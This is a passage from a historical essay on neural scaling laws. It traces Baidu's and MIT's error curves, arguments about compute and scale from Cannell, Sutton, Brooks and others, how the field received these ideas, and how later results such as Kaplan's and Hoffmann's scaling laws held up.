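To estimate computing requirements, the Baidu researchers measured how many operations their networks performed in each training step. The count grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The character model performed about 900 operations per parameter for a passage of 150 characters, or six per character, the same figure that Lourie and colleagues use for modern language models.

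They then imagined training on a single chip much like Nvidia's V100, with 32 gigabytes of memory, running at 80% of its top speed. Multiplying their times by that speed gives the total number of operations:

| Task | Time for one pass through the data | Operations | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | about 85 years | 3 × 10^22 | 272 GB |
| Predicting characters | about 9,600 years | 4 × 10^24 | 1,703 GB |
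| Translation | about 44 years | 2 × 10^22 | 185 GB |
| Speech recognition | 93 days | 1 × 10^20 | 30 GB |
| Naming objects in photographs | 84 days | 9 × 10^19 | 34 GB |

Training speech and image models looked manageable, since about a hundred chips could finish a pass through the training data in a day. Language was much harder, so the researchers worked through the word-level model in detail to see whether anyone could train it at all.

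They first switched to a leaner version of the network, which cut the time by a factor of almost twelve. After they allowed for the chip's slow memory access, a pass would still take more than 11 years. Giving each of 1,024 chips its own copy of the network and different examples to work on cut this to 6.2 days. But each copy needed about 126 GB of memory, four times what a chip had, so they split each copy across four chips and used 512 copies. This took 7.2 days on 2,048 chips, with each chip doing only 14.5% of the arithmetic it was capable of.

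Most of the waste came from moving data. An image network does a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches from memory, so it suits a chip with fast arithmetic and modest memory. The recurrent networks that Baidu used for language did less arithmetic with each number, and their parameters did not fit on one chip. Hestness and colleagues urged designers to add much more memory and larger on-chip caches, though they admitted that this went against the trend in new chips. In *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters*, a talk at an Nvidia conference, Diamos (2019) argued for building whole data centres around AI. He said that some open problems were beyond any individual computer but within reach of the world's largest machines.

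The advice on memory and caches was based on recurrent networks, although transformers were already nearly two years old. The estimates of how many times more data would be needed depended less on the type of network, if the 2017 study was right that a better design lowers the curve without making it steeper.

### Could scale alone reach 5%?

The two 2019 papers project different error rates for image classification. On Baidu's curve, 81 times as many images would reduce the error to 5%. On the formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted to ImageNet, the error never falls below about 19%, no matter how many images and parameters are added. The best system in Baidu's table, with an error of 19.4%, would already be almost at that limit.

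The disagreement comes from the constant c, which Baidu's curves lacked. Rosenfeld and colleagues described the remaining error, which c represents, as intrinsic to the dataset. But they measured it by widening one kind of network with fixed training settings, and a better-trained network might have levelled off at a lower error.

Rosenfeld's thesis contains an experiment that supports this suspicion. He trained one network, the teacher, on part of a collection of small photographs, had it label the rest, and trained student networks of seven sizes on those labels. The four largest students were at least as big as the teacher, so they could in principle have copied its answers perfectly, and the labels contained no random mistakes. Their error still levelled off above zero. Rosenfeld concluded that the training procedure caused the remaining error, and that deep learning might be far from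 the lowest error it could reach. If so, the 19% was partly a limit of the method, and neither paper provides a way to determine how much of it better training would remove.

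## Arguments about training compute and scale, 2015 to 2019

While the groups at Baidu and MIT were measuring how error falls with scale, other people argued about scale without running experiments. They reasoned from the brain, from the history of AI, or from a 2018 OpenAI graph showing how fast training runs were growing. They tried to answer bigger questions than the experimenters did, such as when machines might match people, with much less evidence.

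### A general learner in the brain

In 2015 Jacob Cannell, an independent writer, published *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which argued that people learn nearly all of the procedures their brains use for tasks such as recognising faces or understanding speech. In his view, genes supply a general way of learning, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits. He was arguing against evolved modularity, the view that evolution built the brain from specialised parts, each with its own inborn procedure for a particular task.

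If the brain is one general learner rather than a collection of special procedures, engineers building AI don't have to work out each procedure. They need a single good learning method, enough computing power and the right data.

Cannell's best evidence came from brains with unusual wiring. In 2000, researchers reported rerouting the visual nerves of ferrets to the region that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex and began to process vision, though less well than normal visual cortex. Some blind people find their way by listening to the echoes of clicks, and brain scans published in 2011 showed that they process the echoes mainly in regions that sighted people use for seeing. Cannell added that the genome can hold only limited information, and that neural networks trained with simple, general methods were already outperforming other methods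 at image recognition, speech recognition and Atari games.

His readers objected that all human brains have nearly the same layout, and that damage to the speech regions often impairs speech permanently. If any region could learn any job, they argued, people should recover quickly. Cannell answered that the layout follows from the wiring, since visual regions form where signals from the eyes arrive, and that relearning a language should take about as long as learning it the first time. Both answers are reasonable, but the ferrets' rewired cortex worked less well, so inborn structure probably matters to some degree. Even if the brain is a general learner, the learning methods of 2015 might not have been good enough to match it.

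One critic predicted that engineers would soon stop improving neural networks in general and would instead build one specialised design for vision and another for language. Cannell's side did better on this point. By 2020, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the same simple architecture was competitive with the best and most complex alternatives for both text and images.

### The price of a million lifetimes

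Cannell expected human-level AI to arrive around the time people could train networks with as many neurons and connections as a brain. In 2015 a single GPU could run a network with about 10 billion connections, and he put the brain at about 100 trillion, which implies 10,000 GPUs. He thought 1,000 might be enough, because electronic circuits run much faster than neurons and because biological connections are noisy and redundant.

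In the discussion under the essay, he also estimated what the research would cost:

1. About 100 researchers had worked on image networks for 40 years, each testing perhaps ten designs a year, so the field had needed some 40,000 tests.
2. A whole mind might take about 20 times as many, or roughly a million.
3. Each test would simulate ten years of life, at ten GPU-years for each simulated year. A million tests would therefore take 100 million GPU-years.
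4. At $1,000 per GPU-year, the total comes to $100 billion.

The factor of 20 is a guess, and the other inputs are not much more certain. But Cannell did try to count the trials. Robin Hanson had noted in 1998 that Moravec's toy model lacked such a count.

The essay said that human-level AI "could be surprisingly close, and may appear suddenly", but it gave no year. Years later, Cannell wrote that in 2015 he had expected human-level AI in about ten years, and that he had since moved his estimate to around 2030. The ten-year figure comes from his recollection.

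### One chance in ten

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a more cautious argument on 19 November 2016. He was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley and joined OpenAI soon afterwards, so he barely counts as an outside observer. He used the term "prosaic AGI" for a system that can replicate human behaviour but is developed without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Developers would build it by extending existing methods and using more computing power.

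Christiano gave this a probability of more than 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and he thought learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well over the previous 30 years against approaches that require understanding how to think. He also thought someone in 1990, if forced to describe a concrete way AGI might work, could reasonably have given the same group of methods a 10% to 20% probability.

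He thought that if prosaic AGI was possible at all, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, or between 2026 and 2036. He did not say how large a "significant" chance was, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

Christiano did not need to be confident, because he was deciding what safety researchers should work on. He disagreed with the common argument for waiting until researchers knew what the eventual system would look like, because knowing this in advance could speed up their work only so much. If the most likely design had a one-in-four chance of being right, researchers could bet on it, and knowing the answer beforehand would make their work at most four times as productive. He also guessed that an hour of safety research would be worth about ten times as much if powerful AI came within 15 years, and it was most likely to come that early if existing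 methods turned out to be enough.

Cannell argued that the scaling hypothesis was true. Christiano argued only that it was too plausible to ignore, so someone could accept his argument and still think that scale alone would probably fail.

### OpenAI's graph

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of how much computation the largest training runs had used. It reported that this amount had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. The analysis was written by insiders, including Dario Amodei, but outsiders could now work from its figures.

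The growth in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is consistent with a doubling time of 3.4 months. AlexNet, the image network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train. OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, converts to about 1.6 × 10^23, or 320,000 times as many. That is a little over 18 doublings, which would take about five years at 3.4 months each.

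Cheaper computing explains only a small part of the growth. If the price of computing halves every two years, computing becomes about six times cheaper in five years. The remaining factor of 50,000 had to come from larger budgets, more chips running for longer, and chips better suited to neural networks.

OpenAI's graph, like Moravec's, plotted computing power against time, so it could not show how much better the models had become. A reader who also knew Baidu's 2017 results could have made a rough estimate. Those results imply that a word-level language model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.039, so 300,000 times the compute would lower the loss by 39%.

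### The road to a trillion dollars

Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold each year. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey estimated that this trend could last at most another three and a half to ten years unless the economy changed drastically. The exact figure depended on how much people were prepared to spend and how fast computing got cheaper.

The extrapolation is easy to reproduce. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million in 2020, for about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Computing was more expensive in 2017, so suppose that AlphaGo Zero also cost $5 million. If the trend continued from there, the largest run would reach each of these costs at the following times:

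| Price of computing | $100 million | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | early 2019 | late 2019 | late 2022 |
| Halves every two years | spring 2019 | spring 2020 | summer 2023 |
| Halves every year | summer 2019 | autumn 2020 | autumn 2024 |

The starting cost makes little difference. If AlphaGo Zero had really cost $50 million, every date would be 11 to 16 months earlier.

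Some people who followed AI between 2018 and 2021 concluded from such calculations that training runs would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. Nobody would pay that much, they argued, so the trend had to end before then. They expected another "AI winter", a period in which progress stalls and funding dries up, unless human-level AI arrived first.

Baidu's curve for word-level language models implies that progress would have slowed severely if budgets had stopped growing. The loss falls by about 9% a year when compute grows 11.5-fold a year, but by only a little over 1% a year when budgets are flat and the price of computing halves every two years.

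Ben Garfinkel, who also wrote about OpenAI's graph in 2018, found a further reason for pessimism in it. Many readers had taken the rapid growth in compute as a sign that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. Garfinkel pointed out that anyone who had credited the advances since 2012 mainly to better algorithms should also now give more of the credit to computing power and less to algorithms. If the growth in compute was about to end, future progress would depend more on algorithms, which had contributed less than those people had believed.

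This is a good argument, but it assumes that people already had a fair idea of how much AI had improved. Someone who learns that the inputs grew faster than expected could also conclude that AI's abilities had grown more than anyone had noticed. There was no agreed measure of general progress to settle the matter.

The amount of compute AI systems would be using when the trend ended also matters. Carey's milestone was the compute needed to run a human brain for 18 years, with which an algorithm as efficient as the brain's could in principle match the abilities of an 18-year-old. The date of reaching this milestone depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. At Moravec's 100 trillion instructions per second, 18 years take 5.7 × 10^22 operations, and AlphaGo Zero had already used nearly three times that. At Kurzweil's estimate, 200 times higher, OpenAI's trend would have reached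 the milestone in the middle of 2019.

AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so either Moravec's estimate was too low or the algorithm and training data matter a great deal. Carey had said his comparison held only if the algorithm was as good as the brain's.

The forecast of a slowdown failed mainly because it used too high a growth rate. Later measurements put the doubling time at about 6 to 10 months. At that rate, with the same $5 million start and prices halving every two years, a training run would cost a trillion dollars sometime between 2029 and 2043, not in 2023. GPT-3 was already a strong hint of the slower growth in May 2020. It used about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, while a run on the 3.4-month trend would have used about 550 times as much.

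### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for scale of these years in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay of about two pages. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin, and gave the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason. Most researchers, he argued, had worked as if their computing power would stay constant, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computing power becomes available over slightly more time than a typical project takes, and methods that can use it overtake methods that rely on their designers' knowledge.

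He gave four main examples:

- In chess, Deep Blue won with a fairly simple search on special hardware. It beat programs whose designers had tried to build in an understanding of the game.
- In Go, AlphaGo depended much less on expert knowledge than earlier programs had. AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, then surpassed it.
- In speech recognition, statistical models trained on many recordings outperformed the hand-built systems of the 1970s, and deep learning went further in the same direction.
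- In computer vision, researchers used to design detectors for edges and other features by hand. Convolutional networks, which learn their own detectors, did better with far fewer assumptions.

Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers had been slow to accept that their own insight into a problem mattered less than they hoped. He recommended search and learning, the two techniques that seemed able to keep improving as computing power grew.

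Hanson objected that Moravec had picked examples that suited his argument, and the same objection applies to Sutton. Sutton's essay also has no curve or predicted dates, so readers cannot use it to calculate how much a tenfold increase in compute would improve a system, or when a general method would overtake a specialised one.

Baidu's curves allow a rough estimate of how long it takes for cheaper computing to match a research advance. Suppose a researcher finds a trick that lowers a network's error by 10%, while a rival waits for the price of computing to fall by half every two years. The rival needs about 1.7 times the compute to catch up on photographs, which takes a year and a half, and about 15 times the compute to catch up on predicting words, which takes almost eight years. So "slightly longer than a typical research project" is about right for photographs but too short for language,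 unless the rival's budget also grows.

### Brooks's reply

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks posted a rebuttal, *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI had always needed a great deal of human ingenuity and that Sutton had overlooked where it was applied.

Brooks's first example was the convolutional network, which Sutton had counted as a victory for general methods. Its designers built in the idea that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks argued that if a network had to learn this from examples, training would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose each network's architecture and training method, and he called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI had succeeded without them.

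Sutton and Brooks could both cite the convolutional network as support because it contains one general assumption about pictures and none about particular objects. A reader who commented on Brooks's post suggested that designers should build in knowledge that rules out wrong answers without ruling out right ones, but admitted that it is far from obvious how to do this. By that standard, an assumption about position is safe, but a handmade list of useful features probably isn't.

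Brooks also thought that the networks of the time suffered because they lacked some inborn human abilities, such as seeing a stop sign as red in almost any light. A network trained for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do. Tens of millions of training pictures had not taught the network how an object's colour relates to the colour a camera records. Larger training sets might help, but Brooks argued that people would then be putting their knowledge into the labels instead of the program.

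This objection is stronger for models trained on hand-labelled pictures than for language models, because ordinary text needs no labels, as Banko and Brill's experiment had shown.

The rest of his case concerned the data, money and power that networks needed. Networks could need billions of examples to learn what a person learns from a handful. Only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs, which left out individuals and even large university departments. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Chip designers were trying to save power with special-purpose hardware, but that would tie each chip to a particular kind of network, and people would have to work out which shortcuts were safe.

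His most damaging point was that Moore's law was slowing down, because Sutton had given the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for the lesson. Some computer architects reported that the doubling time of a chip's computing power was moving from one year towards twenty. With a doubling time of twenty years, the rival in the example above would need almost eighty years, instead of eight, to match the clever trick for predicting words.

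However, most of the 300,000-fold growth that OpenAI had reported did not come from Moore's law. Companies could keep using more compute for as long as they were willing to spend more, even if chips hardly improved. Whether Sutton's advice would hold up over the next few years therefore depended largely on budgets, which Carey had studied but neither Sutton nor Brooks tried to forecast.

### Gwern Branwen before 2020

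Gwern Branwen became the best-known outside advocate of the scaling hypothesis in 2020, after doubting it for much of the previous 15 years. In an August 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described how he changed his mind.

In the mid-2000s he read Moravec and Kurzweil, who held that once computers were powerful enough, researchers would find the right algorithms. He thought this "ludicrous" because algorithms seemed to require deep mathematical insight, and he could not see why a supercomputer as powerful as a brain would give anyone that insight. He still kept reading Shane Legg's blog, where Legg updated the same kind of extrapolation every year.

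AlexNet's success in 2012 made him wonder whether this was what they had predicted or an isolated case. Over the following years he noticed that datasets and models kept growing, that researchers went from training on one GPU to two and then eight, and that people kept finding new uses for the same kind of network. He told Patel that there was "no real eureka moment", only small pieces of evidence that steadily accumulated. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, shook him because it could summarise text without having been trained specifically to do so. He treated GPT-3 as the decisive test, because so large a jump in size should have produced an unimpressive model if the believers in scale were wrong.

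This history is plausible, but Legg told it after scaling had succeeded, and he simplified some of it. His forecast, as he gives it in the interview, was a first general system in about 2019, human-like agents in about 2025 and AGI by 2030. His posts match the 2019 date, but they give a range of years for human-level AI instead of a sequence of steps.

Branwen's texts from the time suggest that he took the theory seriously but did not yet rely on it. In 2020 he wrote that his review of 2019 had already made the point that deep learning was easy to predict for anyone who accepted the views of Moravec, Sutskever and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. However, that review covered all of 2019 and so came after GPT-2, and it is easier to say that a theory fits past events than to forecast the next one.

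He recalled in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he had mistakenly believed the curves would bend before GPT-3's size because of several large language models built by other companies, including Google's T5 and Nvidia's MegatronLM. He had expected GPT-3 to have closer to 100 billion parameters, and thought it might become hard to justify going further at that size.

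## How the field received these findings, 2017 to 2019

Branwen, an outsider to the field, became convinced slowly that scale mattered. People working in machine learning received the measured scaling curves politely and treated them as a planning tool. There is little evidence that anyone read them as a forecast of what machines would be able to do.

### What researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 Katja Grace and four colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 who replied estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061, 45 years away. When respondents were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years.

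An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together. The 77-year gap suggests that the researchers had no settled idea of what drove progress. Branwen likewise wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that AI researchers had "no coherent model of how AI progress happens".

The survey also covered narrower tasks. It counted a task as feasible when at least one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year.

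| Task | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write clear, efficient Python code for simple algorithms | about 2024 | OpenAI's Codex wrote short Python programs in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high marks | about 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history exam for high-school students in 2023 |
| Translate most kinds of text as well as an untrained bilingual person | about 2024 | Hard to date, because "most kinds of text" is vague |

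On the two tasks with clear dates, the researchers' forecasts were about three years too late, which is a respectable result. They expected machines to get much better at language within a decade. But the questions were only about when this would happen, so a researcher could give a good date while expecting the progress to come from a new method.

### A tool for planning

Baidu's 2017 study circulated as a preprint. Hestness and colleagues wrote in the abstract that it was "widely believed" that larger datasets and models would improve accuracy, so a busy reader could easily have taken the paper for a more exact version of common knowledge.

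On 28 March 2018 Adrian Colyer, who explained computer science papers on his blog *The Morning Paper*, praised the work of Hestness and colleagues as "a really wonderful study" that might even affect company strategies. He had found it through Nathan Benaich's summary of the quarter's AI news. Colyer remarked that the field had known the value of data for some time, citing Google's 2009 essay on the subject, but he thought it was new that a company could calculate the return on collecting more. He recommended using a small dataset to find a design that suited the problem and only then paying for scale, much as a start-up looks for a product that people want before it expands.

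Colyer's first version also said that more data put a company on "an exponential path of improvement". A reader objected that the curve was a power law, so returns shrink as the data grows. Colyer agreed that his sentence made no sense and corrected it. Even someone as admiring and technically skilled as Colyer could get the main result backwards. In May the data science site KDnuggets reprinted his summary of Hestness and colleagues, bringing it to a wider audience.

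The most substantial response came from the group at MIT. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* called Baidu's power laws "strikingly consistent" but the cost of the search behind them "prohibitive", and offered its formula as a cheaper method. ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for its 2020 meeting as a poster, the least prominent kind of presentation.

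Reviewers seem to have been lukewarm about the MIT group's paper. Ecosyste.ms' *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2020 OpenReview Data* ranks all 2,594 submissions by average score, and the paper is not among the top 697, which all averaged at least 5.5. Accepted papers averaged 6.24. Reviewers could give only 1, 3, 6 or 8, so an average below 5.5 means that at least one of them favoured rejection.

The education company DeepLearning.AI was more favorable to the formula, calling it "an alternative to trial and error" in *Rightsizing Neural Nets*. It objected that the MIT group had mostly changed the width of its networks, and that a single number cannot capture a network's size. Andrew Ng, who had led Baidu's laboratory, founded DeepLearning.AI, but the article does not mention Baidu's study. Like the MIT group, DeepLearning.AI presented the formula only as a way to choose a dataset and a model.

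### The case against scale

The psychologist Gary Marcus published the best-known critique of the period, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, in January 2018, a month after Baidu's study. He listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, the first being how much data it needs. People can learn a new concept from a single sentence. Someone told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can say at once whether they have one, whereas the networks of the time worked best with thousands or millions of examples. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning but thought that general intelligence would also require other techniques, including ones that manipulate symbols.

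This particular example aged badly. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, and it used them correctly in sentences.

Marcus's deeper objection was that networks did well on cases resembling their training examples and often failed on others. Baidu's curves were not evidence against this, because they showed error only on examples from the same source as the training data. A speech recogniser might halve its error on Baidu's test and improve much less on an unfamiliar accent.

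Language researchers had also found that good scores could be misleading. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao studied a test in which systems pick the assumption that makes an argument work. BERT, a language model from Google, scored 77%, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that it relied on cues such as the word "not", which appeared more often in the right answers. When they rebalanced the test to make these cues useless, BERT did no better than chance. A model's error can fall smoothly while it learns to use such cues, so researchers could not have detected the problem from a falling error curve.

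Overfitting was a more theoretical worry. A network with far more parameters than training examples can memorise the examples and learn nothing general. Mathematicians had shown by the early 2000s that neural networks were flexible enough to do this, but many people hoped the usual training methods would prevent it. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels and found that the networks memorised the labels perfectly. Much of the theory of the time sought guarantees that would hold whatever rule a network learned, and no useful guarantee of that kind can cover a network that can memorise noise.

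Theorists therefore could not explain well why a huge network should work, but they had not shown that it would fail. Experimental results were also mixed. In December 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, published *Deep Double Descent*. As their networks grew, the error on new examples could rise and then fall again. Someone who stopped at the rise would have concluded that bigger networks were worse. According to Ecosyste.ms, ICLR's reviewers gave this paper scores of 8, 6 and 6, clearly higher than those for the MIT group's paper.

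The simplest argument against scale came from the small exponents. On Baidu's curve for predicting words, halving the loss would take about 39,000 times the largest sample used, or about 12 trillion words. Roy Schwartz and three colleagues made a more general version of the argument in *Green AI* in July 2019. They described much the same pattern that Baidu had measured, writing that equal steps in accuracy require exponentially larger models, and concluded that researchers should judge new work by its efficiency as well as its accuracy.

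The argument was weaker than it looked. Halving the loss was probably impossible anyway, but the target Baidu's researchers set in 2019 required only 77 billion words, far fewer than Google had used for translation in 2007. Training on them once would take roughly a fifth of the computing DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero. A sceptic who compared these figures could have seen that a large company could afford the run.

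### GPT-2 and the argument over its release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI released only a small version at first, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news or spam. It published larger versions in stages until November. Most of the public argument was about this decision. Newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton titled his blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues".

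The evidence about size was in plain view. GPT-2's paper reported in its abstract that performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. OpenAI had trained four sizes and tested them on LAMBADA, in which a model has to guess the last word of a passage:

| Parameters | Last words guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| 117 million | 46% |
| 345 million | 55% |
| 762 million | 60% |
| 1,542 million | 63% |

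Every larger model did better, and even the largest had not learned all it could from its training text, which suggested that still larger models would improve further. But each doubling in size added about six points at the start of the series and only three at the end, so the results also gave some support to readers who expected the gains to fade.

Some people focused on GPT-2's abilities rather than its release. Within a week, the blogger Scott Alexander published "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence". He was struck that a program trained only to predict text had picked up other skills, such as translating and summarising.

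The pseudonymous writer nost (2021) drew a more deflating conclusion in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He argued that neural networks had been so bad at language before 2018 that most of the advance came with the smallest new models, such as the small versions of BERT and GPT-2. In his view, making them larger brought out abilities that were already there and made them more reliable, but added nothing fundamentally new. He predicted that future models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. Later models proved him wrong, and he had stopped endorsing parts of the essay by the time he published it, but it was a defensible reading of the evidence from 2019.

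### Why so few people followed the curves up

Most explanations of why the field neglected these findings come from people who already knew scaling had worked. In *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*, an oral history that *Quanta Magazine* published in 2025, language researchers remembered GPT-3 as a shock. Memories like these are decent evidence that few of them expected it, but much weaker evidence of why they didn't.

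These findings got little attention partly because researchers had too much to read. ICLR considered 507 papers for its 2017 meeting and 2,594 for its 2020 meeting. A preprint that confirmed a common belief had to compete with thousands of papers reporting something new.

The cost of computing power was an obstacle for universities. Baidu's study used 50 years of computing time, which would have cost about $1.3 million at the roughly $3 an hour that Amazon charged in 2018 for one of its fastest GPUs. Few academic groups could have repeated the work, let alone extended it. Cost does not explain the behaviour of Google or DeepMind, which, as Branwen pointed out, had the hardware, budgets and people.

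In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen attributed Google Brain's and DeepMind's reluctance to bet on scale to their outlook. He described Google Brain as too practical and focused on the short term for such expensive speculation. He said DeepMind expected to build intelligence one module at a time and had enough money from Google that it did not need to take the risk. In his view, the bet made more sense for OpenAI, which had neither a rich parent company nor a large staff. Branwen was writing as an outsider, and his account of the companies' motives is partly guesswork.

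Researchers' taste for new methods probably also mattered. RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, kept BERT's design but was trained for longer and on about ten times as much text, with much better results. According to Ecosyste.ms, all three ICLR reviewers gave the paper a 6 and the conference rejected it, although it accepted about four in five papers with that average. ALBERT, which altered BERT's design to need fewer parameters, averaged 7.33, and the conference gave it a more prominent slot. Papers with the keywords "compositionality" or "deep learning theory", both among the most common, tended to get high ratings. But the list doesn't include reasons for any decision, and ICLR gave the same kind of slot to *Scaling Autoregressive Video Models*, so its reviewers were not opposed to scale itself.

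Ilya Sutskever, whom Branwen quotes, said that the ideas already existed, and that what was missing was data and computing power, and then "conviction" that the combination would work. He had shown that conviction as early as 2014. But he co-founded the company whose bet succeeded, and interviewers seldom ask people about the conviction that led them to back a failed method.

These accounts give too little weight to reasonable doubt. Someone could accept that loss would keep falling, and that a model which predicted text well enough would have most human abilities, and still doubt that abilities would improve fast enough along the way to matter. Most researchers disagreed with the enthusiasts on this last point. Companies can buy a noticeable gain in ability if it takes ten times the compute, but nobody will ever buy one that takes a hundred successive tenfold increases. Most of the valuable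 abilities might also depend on the final reductions in loss, which are too small to measure reliably.

Before GPT-2, there was hardly any evidence about how fast models' abilities would improve. Branwen admitted that the argument for learning from prediction had always reminded him of a magic trick. Computer scientists already knew of algorithms that would solve AI in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe, and he had seen no reason to think learning from prediction was different.

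A company deciding in 2018 whether to spend millions of dollars on a language model could therefore estimate the model's loss but had little idea what the model would be able to do. This uncertainty seems to explain the large companies' hesitation better than a lack of computing power or nerve does. In 2020, Branwen asked whether anyone had quantitatively predicted the scale at which the new abilities appeared, and answered, "Not that I know of".

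## How the measured curves held up after 2020

In January 2020, a team at OpenAI published the first tested law relating a language model's loss to its training compute. The team's experiments, and later ones at other laboratories, also tested the claims that the groups at Baidu and MIT had made in 2017 and 2019, respectively.

### A law for compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured how the loss fell as one resource grew while the others were plentiful enough not to hold it back:

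| What grows | Exponent | Cut in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

Baidu's word models imply a compute exponent of about 0.039, so transformers improved a little faster with compute than a reader of the 2017 paper would have expected. A transformer's shape hardly mattered, since one with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similar-sized one with 48 narrower layers.

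Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". They advised a team with ten times the compute to make its model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. They also advised stopping training while the loss is still about 10% above the level where it would settle. By their formula, a large model trained this way reaches a given loss with 65% less compute than a smaller model trained almost to the end.

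"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" describes the two Baidu papers as perhaps the closest to its own work. A footnote adds that Rosenfeld's paper, which makes similar predictions, appeared after that work was finished.

### GPT-3 on the curve, and Gopher off it

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI tested the law in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by training eight models on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest had 125 million parameters and the largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many as any model in Kaplan's study. The power law continued for another hundredfold increase in compute, with losses deviating only slightly from the predicted curve. The Bell Labs group's curve had held up in the same kind of test in 1993, over a fivefold increase in data.

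Kaplan and colleagues had also worked out that their own laws must eventually fail. They recommended increasing data only as compute to the power of about 0.27. Since loss falls as data to the power of 0.095, the loss of a model short of data can fall only as compute to the power of about 0.03, while the compute law predicts a fall as compute to the power of 0.050. The two curves must therefore cross, and beyond the crossing the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data allow. They estimated that the crossing would come at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 9 × 10^23 operations, though they thought each figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute.

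In December 2021, DeepMind described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that used almost twice as much compute as GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line on many tests, but that Gopher was noticeably off it. Either the trend was bending at this size, or Gopher had been trained on too little text. A few months later, DeepMind trained a smaller model on more text and showed that Gopher had been trained on too little.

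### How fast a model should grow

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and training data. They looked for the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, compared models of different sizes on nine fixed budgets, and fitted a formula to all the results. Each method implied that, as the budget grows, parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

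The formula is the three-term sum that Rosenfeld's group had used in 2019. It leads to a rule for growth in a few steps:

1. The loss is E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The compute C is 6 × N × D.
2. Making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the compute unchanged. At the best division, the gain from the first change equals the harm from the second, so α × A × N^(−α) = β × B × D^(−β).
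3. N^α is therefore proportional to D^β. Since C is proportional to N × D, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)).

The second step is the condition that Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote down two and a half years earlier, with α and β swapped. Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which gives exponents of about 0.45 for parameters and 0.55 for data.

Baidu's rule can also be written in terms of compute. The number of parameters in the best word model grew as D^0.68, where D is the amount of training data. If compute, C, is proportional to parameters times data, then C grows as D^1.68, so data grows as C^0.60 and parameters as C^0.40.

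| Rule | Parameters grow as | Data grows as | Growth in parameters for ten times the compute | Growth in data for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's word models | C^0.40 | C^0.60 | 2.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
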